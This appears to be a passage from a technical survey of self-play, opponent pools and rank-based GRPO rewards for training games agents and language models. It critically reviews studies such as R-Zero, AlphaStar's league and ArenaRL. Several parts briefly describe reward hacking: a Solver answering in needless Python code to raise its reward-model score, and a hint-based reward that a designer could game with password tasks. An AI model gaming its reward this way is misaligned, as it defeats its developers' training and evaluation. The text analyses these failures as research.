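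In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at tic-tac-toe against one of two fixed opponents of different strength, Gemini-2.5-Flash or Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B was the stronger player, with a 66% success rate against Gemini. After training, each model played 100 test games against Gemini. The one trained against Gemini won 46%, and the one trained against Qwen3-14B won 75%. The difference is too large to be luck in the test games, and it is more striking because the model that did worse had trained against the test opponent.

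The results differed for *Who's the Spy*, a game in which players describe a secret word and try to identify the player who was given a different one. Training against Gemini led to 38% success and training against Qwen3-14B to 33%, a gap small enough to be chance. The two opponents were almost equally good at this game. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the choice of opponent mainly affects performance on the game used in training, although the models trained on tic-tac-toe also differed by more than five points on average across four general benchmarks.

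These results don't contradict those of Yuan and colleagues, because Lyu and colleagues compared two fixed opponents and didn't test self-play. They do raise a puzzle about disengagement, though. The small model won only 1% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini before training, so it should have learned almost nothing from an even stronger opponent.

Several details of the training probably preserved the learning signal. A draw earned half a point and a badly formatted answer lost a tenth of a point, so games the model didn't win could still earn different rewards. The researchers also sampled games in groups of 16. A model that wins 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of winning at least one game in 16, and the training kept only the quarter of the data with the most varied results. A weak learner can therefore learn from a strong opponent, as long as it does better in some games than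 in others and the algorithm concentrates on those games.

### Models that set their own problems

A language model that answers questions or follows instructions has no ready-made opponent. Some developers create one by having a model set the problems as well as solve them. The problems should then get harder as the solver improves, much as Hillis hoped his lists would.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) use a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both Challenger and Solver. With a special prompt, the model acts as the Challenger and writes an instruction. Without that prompt, it acts as the Solver and writes several answers, which a separate reward model scores. The Solver's reward for each answer is its score minus the average score for that instruction. The Challenger's reward is higher when that average is lower, so it is rewarded for writing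 instructions that the Solver handles badly.

This gives the Challenger an incentive to write impossible instructions. After 500 training iterations, a typical instruction was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, the Challenger was writing requests for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. If every answer to such a request is equally poor, the Solver learns nothing from it, just as the hosts learned nothing from unbeatable parasites.

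The Solver can also exploit the scoring. In some runs, play degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver answered most instructions in Python code, even when code was no use, because this raised its score. To fix this, the researchers added a second score of up to seven points, with which the original model rates whether the instruction is clear and the answer helpful. Both roles receive this score on top of their competitive reward, so the Challenger no longer gains just by making the Solver fail.

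The gains were modest. Kuba and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the original Llama. Ties count separately, so a model no better than the original would win about a third of the comparisons. Models trained by self-play won 40.1% without the quality score and 40.6% with it, while the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions won 40.9%. The quality score mattered more when self-play continued from the model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, whose win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it. Kuba and colleagues say that the score lets training continue more or less indefinitely, but this claim is about stability and doesn't mean that the model keeps getting better.

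R-Zero, another system from 2025, avoids rewarding impossible problems. Its Challenger writes a maths question, and its Solver, a separate model built from the same base, answers it several times. If *s* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*. The reward is highest when half the answers match, zero when they all do, and low when they are scattered, as they might be for an impossible question. R-Zero has no answer key, so the Solver trains to reproduce its own most common answer.

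Even so, R-Zero's gains shrank as training continued. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked its average score on seven maths benchmarks over five rounds of training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five. An 8-billion-parameter model kept more of its gain, rising from 49.2 to 54.7 and ending at 53.1.

Li and colleagues blame repetition. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch, but the Challenger can reuse questions from earlier rounds without penalty. It can also keep the mathematics and change only the story, for instance by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. The penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied, but the share of new questions that GPT-4o classified as equivalent to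 earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

The R-Diverse system makes two main changes to R-Zero. It stores past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them, and it mixes some old questions into the Solver's training so that the Solver doesn't forget them. It judges resemblance by having a coding model write a short program to solve each question, then comparing the programs instead of the wording. Repetition fell from 59% to 53%, and the smaller model's maths score kept rising, reaching 52.6 after five rounds. The score reached only 49.6 without the stored questions and 50.5 without the program comparison.

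R-Diverse still trains the Solver on its own most common answers, so mistakes in those answers can't be the whole reason for R-Zero's collapse. R-Diverse's questions also stayed at the right difficulty for the Solver. In each round, the previous round's Solver could answer between 47% and 51% of the new questions, while the untrained model's success rate fell from 47.5% on the first round's questions to 39% on the fifth's.

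However, five rounds is a short test, with 25 training steps for the Challenger and 75 for the Solver. The averages also don't show that the larger model's score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, fell from 16.7 before training to 12.2 afterwards.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the problem-setter earns its reward. A model first acts as the designer, writing a hint and a complete practice environment in Python, such as a game with its own rules and scoring. The same model then tries the environment with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is the difference between the two scores. If the model scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the designer earns 0.5. The designer earns nothing for a trivial task, where the model succeeds either way, or for an impossible one, where the hint doesn't help.

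The system also gives the designer documents from a large text collection and a memory of earlier environments. The documents matter because a model that only questions itself can't easily pose problems beyond what it already knows. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best fixed-environment method across eight benchmarks in maths, science, code and reasoning. This result supports adapting problems to the learner, but it doesn't show whether SPADE is better than R-Diverse.

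The hint-based reward has its own loophole. A designer could write a task that amounts to guessing a password, then reveal the password in the hint. This would maximize the gap, but the model would learn nothing useful. Anyone using this reward therefore needs to check what the hints contain.

### Noticing a fading signal and restoring it

The simplest sign that an opponent is too weak or too strong to learn from is a win rate close to 0% or 100%. When an algorithm compares games in groups, a more direct measure is the share of groups in which every game has the same result, because those groups use computing power but contribute nothing to win-or-loss learning. With 16 games per group and no draws, this almost never happens at a win rate of 50%, but it happens in 19% of groups at a win rate of 90% and in 85% at 99%.

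A model that always wins when it moves first and always loses when it moves second averages a 50% win rate, but its results only reflect who started. A 50% average therefore doesn't guarantee a useful training signal, and designers should look at each role separately. Yuan and colleagues compare each result with the average for the same role, so that the model doesn't get credit for moving first.

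R-Zero shows that problems of a suitable difficulty can also stop being useful. The warning signs are repetition across rounds and increasingly predictable output from the problem-setter. A fixed outside test is essential because a competitive score can look normal while ability falls. The test should run often enough to catch a peak like R-Zero's, which came after only three rounds.

If the learner nearly always wins, the designer can switch to its latest copy, find a stronger opponent or add a handicap. If it nearly always loses, a weaker opponent helps, and so does partial credit for draws or progress. When two different learners compete and one has a built-in advantage, rewarding that side for close contests is safer than rewarding it for every win. If the problems become repetitive, the designer can keep a memory of past ones or bring in outside material.

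It is important to act early because more training doesn't restore a lost signal. The disengaged hosts got worse with every generation that passed without intervention. Once an outside test shows a clear decline, it is usually better to return to the best saved checkpoint and change the opponent before continuing. A learner that only plays against its latest copy can also forget how to beat older ones, which is a reason to keep some of them as opponents.

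## Choosing a pool of opponents when strength is not a single scale

Strength isn't always a single scale, so a newer version of a program can beat its predecessor and still lose to an older one. Suppose version B wins 70% of its games against version A, and version C wins 70% against B. If a single rating fully described each version's strength, C would beat A about 84% of the time. But C may have learned to beat B in a way that leaves it vulnerable to A's style of play, so that A wins 70% of its games against C. Game theorists call this pattern non-transitivity, and its simplest example is rock-paper-scissors.

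| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Overall win rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 30% | 70% | 50% | 1500 |
| B | 70% | – | 30% | 50% | 1500 |
| C | 30% | 70% | – | 50% | 1500 |

All three versions get the same rating. A Bradley–Terry fit sets ratings so that each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each version wins half its games overall, as equal ratings predict. But equal ratings also predict a 50% win rate in every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time.

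Suppose program B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each 70% of the time. A developer who compared each new version only with the last one would see steady progress. A 70% win rate corresponds to 147 rating points, so moving from A to B, from B to C, and from C to a program that plays like A would appear to add about 440 points. Training can repeat this cycle indefinitely because each new version beats its current opponent.

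### A game with no best player

The disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues has this problem everywhere. Each player is a point in a disc, and player *v* = (v₁, v₂) gets the following score against player *w* = (w₁, w₂):

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

A positive score means that *v* is more likely to win, and φ can be read as the natural logarithm of *v*'s odds of winning. The formula equals the product of the two players' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from *v* to *w*. Every player therefore tends to beat those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and lose to those less than half a turn clockwise. If three players are spaced evenly around the rim of a disc of radius 1, each beats the next one anticlockwise 70% of the time, as with A, B and C.

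The best reply to any player lies on the rim, a quarter-turn clockwise. A learner that always finds the best reply to its latest copy returns to where it started after four rounds. A learner that takes small steps also circles the disc, but more slowly. Moving outwards makes both its wins and its losses more decisive, and every player's average score against the whole disc is zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player zero-sum game with symmetrical roles is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, which Elo ratings describe perfectly, the result depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents cancel its losses against others. Most games have both parts. Self-play relies on the transitive part, so a designer needs to know how large the cyclic part is at the level where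 the system plays.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy playing tend to be shaped like a spinning top, with strength as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. In the middle, many strategies are about equally good and counter one another. Near the top, few strategies remain and skill decides most games. The bottom is also narrow, because few strategies lose to everything.

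"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles of strategies exist. If each player can send the other *n* bits through its moves while either can still win, then 2ⁿ strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses among themselves. Each strategy identifies itself through its opening moves, reads the opponent's identity in the same way, looks up which of them is supposed to win, and plays to produce that result. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by filling its own half of the board in a chosen order, and either can still resign afterwards. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

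These strategies lose games on purpose by prior arrangement, which no serious player would do. The abstract presents the result as a proof of the spinning-top shape, but Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that it isn't one. A game could have enormous cycles and still not get narrower towards the top.

The evidence for the shape comes from measurements on nine games. Eight were small board games, such as Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each, the researchers collected about 1,000 players by running search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. The ninth game was StarCraft II, a video game, for which they used 900 players from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar system.

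The width at each level was measured by sorting players into groups. The first group contains the players in a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of players that no other player beats on average. Removing that group and repeating the process with the remaining players gives the next group, and so on. A large group means that many styles coexist at that level. In all nine games, the groups were largest at middling strength and smaller at both ends.

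The researchers' choice of players may have exaggerated this shape. Deeper searches leave fewer moves to chance, so strong programs differ less from one another, and the researchers removed duplicates. They also note that the shape found among AlphaStar's players reflects its training more than StarCraft itself. The pattern didn't appear in some games that theorists designed for study. In Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the groups kept growing with strength, and the result for Kuhn poker was similar.

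A second proof by Czarnecki and colleagues gives a sufficient pool size for an idealised game made of layers. Every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below, so cycles occur only within a layer. Training replaces one member of the pool at a time with a strategy that beats the whole pool. If a layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, a pool containing only rock can cycle through paper and scissors and back to rock. If the pool contains all three, the replacement must come from a higher layer. Training is therefore certain to reach the top if the pool has at least as many members as the largest layer that training still has to pass through.

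Real games don't have such neat layers, and measuring their width would mean searching the whole game, so the researchers also simulated training with their sampled players. They started with a pool of the weakest and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the pool on average. Small pools got stuck in cycles. Larger ones got further before cycling, and above a critical size nearly all reached the strongest player. No pool was large enough in the disc game, while a pool of one was enough in a purely Elo-like game.

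If the hypothesis holds, a system needs its widest pool at middling strength and can use a narrower one as it approaches the top. A system that starts out strong, because it uses search or has learned from human games, may never need the widest pool. This could explain why AlphaZero did so well when it trained against only its latest copy. The hypothesis gives no formula, however, for how large the pool should be in a new game.

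### Sampling past versions

The simplest remedy, fictitious self-play, is to save a copy of the learner at regular intervals and draw its opponents at random from all the saved copies. If the learner finds the best reply to the whole pool each time, the mixture of past versions converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. In practice, the disengagement problem returns, because the learner wastes many games on early versions that it beats almost every time.

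Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reduced this waste in AlphaStar by giving some opponents more games than others. If *x* is the learner's win rate against an opponent, one rule weights that opponent by (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as *p* increases. Another rule uses x(1 − x), which favours even matches. The same quantity, written P(1 − P), determines how much a learner gains from one more rating point. The table compares the rules for a pool of three opponents, with *p* set to 2.

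| Opponent | Learner's win rate | Share of games, uniform | Share of games, hardest first | Share of games, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Recent version | 50% | 33% | 28% | 55% |
| Strong counter-strategy | 20% | 33% | 72% | 35% |

By default, AlphaStar used the rule that favours the hardest opponents. A rare counter-strategy barely affects the average win rate over a large pool, so a learner that maximises that average can ignore it. The other rule suits a learner that is still losing to almost every opponent.

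Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a scaled-down experiment that used one map and one of StarCraft's three playable races. The last column shows the learner's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating against test players | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
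| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest copy, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against only the latest copy produced a rating just 21 points below the best method's, but the player lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions, a weakness not visible in its rating. Training against only past copies prevented this forgetting but lowered the rating by hundreds of points. Training against a mixture of the latest and past copies avoided both problems.

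Each of these points represents a smaller difference in strength than a standard Elo point, because the formula Vinyals and colleagues give uses *e*, about 2.7, where the standard one uses 10. The 376-point gap between the latest-copy and uniform methods implies a win rate of about 72%, compared with 90% on the standard scale.

In a more recent badminton simulation, *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) trained players on single rallies and rewarded them only for winning. For the first 3 million steps, the opponents were mostly recent versions of the players. One set of runs then continued this way, while another switched to a wider mix that drew 70% of opponents from the whole history of training, with more weight on later versions.

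With mostly recent opponents, the players stopped improving at around 3 million steps. With a wider mix that included older versions, they improved until 5 or 6 million steps before they also plateaued. These figures are averages over five runs of each kind, and individual runs varied. The wider mix also doubled the share of simple rule-based opponents, from 5% to 10%, so the older versions may not explain all of the improvement.

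### Leagues with opponents that look for weaknesses

Past versions only expose weaknesses that the learner's own ancestors could exploit. AlphaStar's full training therefore added opponents whose job was to find new ones. DeepMind (2019) compared them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to beat everyone else. The league had three kinds of learner:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, are the players that the developers intend to use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against all past players weighted by difficulty, and 15% against past players that they could no longer beat or that had exploited them. They saved a copy to the league every 2 billion steps.
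- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, trained to beat the main agents. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three, or after 4 billion steps, it left a copy in the league and went back to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human players.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that beat everyone in the league. They left a copy after beating every player more than 70% of the time, or after 2 billion steps, and then had a 25% chance of starting again.

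Restarting the exploiters makes them look for new attacks. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good player overall, since even a crude surprise attack is useful if the main agent can't stop it. A copy of the exploiter stays in the league, so the main agent loses games if it forgets how to defend against that attack. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents mostly practises against their past versions until it reaches that rate.

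In the reduced experiment, main agents without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points implies a win rate of about 67% under the formula Vinyals and colleagues used. They also measured how well each league did as a group when it and its rival could each choose their best mix of players. This score rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%, a much larger change than in the main agents' ratings.

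The comparison probably overstates the benefit of exploiters somewhat. The test players included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had trained with exploiters faced a familiar kind of opponent. Adding exploiters also means training more networks, and a main agent given that extra computing power might have improved without them.

The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. On StarCraft's official online ladder, the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so their opponents couldn't study them and prepare a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the ladder results therefore don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is. Its main agent later proved fragile against some uncommon counter-strategies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft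 II* proposes giving each exploiter a specific goal, and reports that such exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

### Training against every previous champion

A league trains several learners at once. A procedure that takes less compute trains one player at a time, each against all the previous winners. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure on Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. Each warrior tries to crash the others and be the last one running. It can overwrite their code, copy itself around the memory, or search for enemies before it attacks.

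The procedure starts with one warrior. In each round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and the simulator tests them in battle against the earlier champions. At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of credit, so a warrior gains by outliving the others and by eliminating them early. The search groups warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best warrior in each group. Keeping only the best warrior overall made the search noticeably worse. The winner of the round joins the list of champions and is never changed afterwards.

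Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 283 of them, or 96%, at least one evolved warrior won or tied, and for 89% at least one won outright. Yet a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human warriors on average. The collective figure mainly shows that nearly every human warrior has a weakness that a specialist can find. (The paper's introduction describes the 27.9% as defeats, but the figure includes ties.)

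They then ran the procedure for many rounds from each of 96 human warriors and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. Champions from later rounds tended to beat or tie with a larger share of them. One champion beat 80% and beat or tied with 85%, but they picked it as an example of strong performance, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. They show the average for each round only in a graph.

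The researchers also varied how many previous champions each new warrior had to face. Using ten instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors triples among the champions by 77%. A warrior counted as defeating another if it had a higher average score over 20 battles, so some of these triples may be due to chance between closely matched warriors.

It is less clear that the growing history made the warriors more general. They became more general over the rounds even when they faced only the previous champion, and the text doesn't compare the gain across history lengths. Each round also started from all the earlier champions, so later warriors benefited from more total search. A fairer test would give the same amount of search to warriors that face one fixed opponent throughout, which the single-round experiment doesn't do.

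Separate runs also drifted towards similar behaviour, although their code stayed as varied as before. This fits the spinning top's narrowing shape, but the effect was weak and visible only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

### What a wide pool costs

The most obvious drawback of training a pool of opponents is the computing power it takes. AlphaStar's league trained 12 learners, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips for 44 days. Only three were main agents, and the other nine existed to give them better opponents.

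A wide pool can also slow learning, as it did in AlphaStar's reduced experiment, where training equally against all past versions gave the lowest rating. Each addition also matters less as the pool grows. A learner that samples uniformly from 900 players meets a newly discovered counter-strategy in about one game in 900, which is too rare to teach it much. Weighting opponents by difficulty solves this, but the designer then has to keep estimating the learner's win rate against every member.

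Most projects can reasonably start with AlphaStar's even split between the latest copy and past versions weighted by difficulty. Exploiters are worth training when real opponents will be able to study the system. The latest copy may be enough in a game where newer versions reliably beat all older ones.

### Finding cycles in a table of results

A designer can test whether strength is a single scale by saving versions at regular intervals, having every pair play the same number of games, and arranging the win rates in a table from oldest to newest. If strength is a single scale, newer versions beat older ones throughout the table. Patches where an old version beats a newer one are a sign of forgetting or cycling. In Ding's table of 30 versions, later ones usually won, but in some patches the result depended on the particular pairing.

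Czarnecki and colleagues give a quick way to count three-way cycles. They use a matrix with a 1 wherever the row player beats the column player and a 0 elsewhere. When this matrix is cubed, each number on the diagonal is the number of three-way cycles that include that player, so the sum of the diagonal divided by three is the total. The method doesn't work for longer cycles because it also counts routes that pass through the same player twice.

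Luck can produce many apparent cycles. If three versions are equally strong and chance decides each pairing, they form a cycle a quarter of the time. Thirty equal versions contain 4,060 possible triples, so about 1,000 of them would look like cycles. With 200 games per pairing, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Counting one version as beating another only when it wins more than 57% of their games removes almost all the false cycles.

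A table of win rates can also have a large cyclic part without containing any cycles. Suppose B beats A 70% of the time and C beats B 70% of the time, but C beats A only 55% of the time. C is the best of the three, and there is no cycle. To separate the cyclic part from the part that ratings explain, we convert each win rate into rating points, which gives 147, 147 and 35, and then average each version's results, counting zero for its result against itself. This gives ratings of −61 for A, 0 for B and +61 for C. These ratings imply gaps of 61, 61 and 121 points, so the actual results differ from them by +86, +86 and −86. Those differences form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and here they are larger than the rating gap between neighbouring versions.

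During training, the current version's lowest win rate against any past version is a warning sign that takes fewer games to measure, since only the current version has to be tested. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the Nash equilibrium among all the players so far. The equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players, which suggests that AlphaStar's league wasn't cycling through the same strategies. If old versions keep a large share of the equilibrium, the newer ones haven't fully replaced them.

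These checks can't detect a cycle if one of its members hasn't been trained. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. The tables for superhuman Go programs also lacked a member of the cycle until researchers trained attackers to beat those programs.

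## Rewarding a language model's answers by their rank

Many developers train a language model by comparing several of its own answers to the same request. The answers are well matched, but a judge model has to decide which is best, and the judge's mistakes affect the training.

### How GRPO amplifies a judge's mistakes

Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and obtains a reward for each. It then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the group's average. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If answer *i* has reward *r_i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, its advantage is

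A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, puts every group on the same scale. If a judge scores four answers at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 give the same advantages, although the differences between the scores are a tenth as large.

This is a problem when the differences are no larger than the judge's random errors. Suppose the error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.03. If one answer is truly better than another by 0.2, the judge almost never gets their order wrong. If it is better by only 0.02, the judge gets the order wrong about 32% of the time, yet GRPO responds as strongly as it does to the larger difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the squared error in GRPO's updates. For a given amount of noise, this bound quadruples each time the spread of rewards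 halves. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) finds the same problem in training recommendation systems, where chance can decide which answers get a positive advantage.

The simplest remedy is to skip the division by σ. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, did this because they found that the division amplified noise in fine-grained scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") also subtracts the mean without dividing by σ. Without the division, groups with nearly equal scores have little effect on the model. But the division only changes a group's weight relative to other groups, not how much of its signal is noise. If the judge can barely separate the answers to any prompt, skipping the division makes the updates smaller without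 making them more accurate.

### ArenaRL's tournament

ArenaRL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for tasks such as travel planning, tries to get more accurate judgments by comparing answers in pairs. For a group of *N* answers, it works as follows:

1. The model writes one answer by choosing the most likely word at every step. This answer is the anchor. The model writes the other N − 1 answers with some randomness so that they differ.
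2. The judge compares each of the other answers with the anchor. It reads the reasoning, tool use and final answer of both, and scores them against a list of criteria. It then repeats the comparison in the opposite order, and ArenaRL adds the two sets of scores. This cancels any fixed bonus for being shown first.
3. These scores determine the seeding for a knockout tournament, in which the best seed meets the worst, the second-best meets the second-worst, and so on. The top two seeds can't meet before the final.
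4. The answers rank according to how far they got. Their accumulated scores decide the order of answers that lost in the same round.
5. Each rank, counting the winner as 0, becomes a reward of r = 1 − rank/(N − 1).
6. GRPO's formula standardises these rewards into advantages, and the model's parameters change accordingly.

Without seeding, the two best answers could meet in the first round, and the loser would finish in the bottom half. With eight answers, ArenaRL needs 14 comparisons, seven for the seeding and seven for the tournament, while comparing every pair would take 28. With 16 answers, it needs 30 instead of 120. Using fewer comparisons makes the bottom half of the ranking less reliable, because those answers all lose in the first round and only the judge's scores put them in order.

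### What first place is worth

For N = 8, the rewards run from 1 down to 0 in steps of one seventh. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.327, so first place gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.327, or about +1.53. The table compares these advantages with the ones GRPO would calculate directly from scores if the judge gave the best answer 0.95 and the other seven 0.80.

| Place | Reward from rank | Advantage from rank | Advantage from scores |
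|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | +1.53 | +2.65 |
| 2nd | 0.86 | +1.09 | −0.38 |
| 3rd | 0.71 | +0.65 | −0.38 |
| 4th | 0.57 | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| 5th | 0.43 | −0.22 | −0.38 |
| 6th | 0.29 | −0.65 | −0.38 |
| 7th | 0.14 | −1.09 | −0.38 |
| 8th | 0.00 | −1.53 | −0.38 |

First place receives an advantage of +1.53 however narrow the win. In this example, ranking under-rewards the outstanding answer and creates large differences among seven equal ones. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that one answer's advantage in a group of N can reach √(N − 1) when calculated from scores. When advantages are calculated from ranks, first place always receives √(3(N − 1)/(N + 1)), which is 1 for two answers, 1.63 for 16, and never more than 1.73.

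The reward for first place doesn't fade the way it does against a fixed opponent, because the other answers improve along with the winner. But the average reward is always 0.5, so it can't show whether the model is improving, and *Tournament-GRPO* therefore relies on outside tests.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, explain how a model can learn from rewards whose average never changes. An algorithm that maximised the group's average reward would learn nothing from win rates within the group, because one answer's gain is always another's loss. GRPO instead credits each answer with its own reward minus the average reward of the others, so training becomes a zero-sum tournament. Gao and colleagues show that this amounts to self-play, in which the model shifts towards answers that tend to beat its current ones. As in other self-play,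 the model can keep returning to the same kinds of answer if the judge's preferences form a cycle.

When all eight answers are equally good, one of them still gets +1.53 and another −1.53. These random errors average out over many groups, but they slow learning. With two answers, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. If the judge picks the better answer with probability *p*, that answer's average advantage is 2*p* − 1, which is 0.8 for a judge that is right 90% of the time, 0.2 at 60%, and zero at 50%. As the judge gets less accurate, the updates stay the same size, but less of each one is useful.

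Small differences between answers can therefore still produce large advantages under ranking. Eight evenly spaced scores would give the same advantages as the ranks. ArenaRL can only do better than score-based GRPO if comparing answers side by side orders them more accurately, or if the judge has more information.

### Results on travel planning

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,600 examples of travel planning by stronger models, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,626 further requests. The test had 250 requests, such as to plan a day in a city or find nearby places. Two judge models compared each answer with a reference answer from a strong commercial model. The win rate is the share of these comparisons, excluding ties, that the trained model won. The table shows the results for groups of eight answers.

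| Method | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 16.4% |
| Comparing each answer with the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (pairs answers with equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination with a random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Comparing every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did about as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. With only 250 test requests, the 0.4-point difference is too small to be meaningful, and even the two-point gap between the two knockout formats could be due to chance.

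In the main experiment, ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO trained on the judge's scores. GRPO did not improve on the fine-tuned model. Ranking probably explains only part of this gap. ArenaRL used groups of 16 answers, and its win rate was 32.5% with groups of eight and 20.8% with groups of two. Its judge also read the model's reasoning and tool use, while the judge in the GRPO run saw only the final answers.

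On a second test, which asked for research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of its comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. These figures count only valid answers. ArenaRL produced valid answers for 99 of the 100 questions, and GRPO for 17.

One of the two evaluation judges, Qwen3-Max, had also been the judge in training, so a model that had only learned to score well with Qwen3-Max would have an advantage in the test. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge models' verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the gains are only an adaptation to one judge, but the disagreements, about a quarter of cases, could still favour ArenaRL. Separate results for the other judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, would be a more direct check. ArenaRL also improved the accuracy of place searches on Amap, a Chinese map service, where explicit criteria determine which results are correct.

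### Repeating the tournament

ArenaRL uses seeding to reduce the luck of the draw, while Tournament-GRPO repeats the tournament. It pairs eight answers at random, gives each winner a point, and continues until one answer is left. It then runs the tournament again with a new draw, up to eight times in the experiments, and adds up the points. It rescales the totals so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0, and gives each correctly formatted answer a bonus of 1, so a badly formatted answer can never outscore a well-formatted one. GRPO then standardises the resulting scores.

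After one tournament, the points are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If all the answers are correctly formatted, the champion's advantage is +2.02, and the four first-round losers get −0.83 each. Repeating the tournament separates these four. It also restores some information about how much the answers differ, because an answer that wins every tournament finishes further ahead than one that wins half of them.

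The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports. The table shows its scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of such reports, after two passes through the training data. The ten tournament settings differ in the number of repeats and in whether the judge picks one of two answers or two of four.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 |
| One overall score per answer, GRPO | 32.1 |
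| One overall score per answer, Dr. GRPO | 37.4 |
| A score for each criterion, GRPO | 41.2 |
| A score for each criterion, Dr. GRPO | 37.5 |
| A score for each criterion, standardised separately (GDPO) | 50.7 |
| Win rate against every other answer | 50.6 |
| Repeated tournaments, average of ten settings | 51.8 |
| Repeated tournaments, best of ten settings | 55.1 |

The abstract of *Tournament-GRPO* claims an improvement of 4.52 points over the strongest alternative. That figure is the gap between the best of ten tournament settings and the method that compares every pair of answers, but GDPO scored slightly higher than that method. The average tournament setting was only about one point ahead of either. Each setting was trained only once, and in each format the setting with three repeats scored lower than those with two or four, which suggests that luck can move a score by several points.

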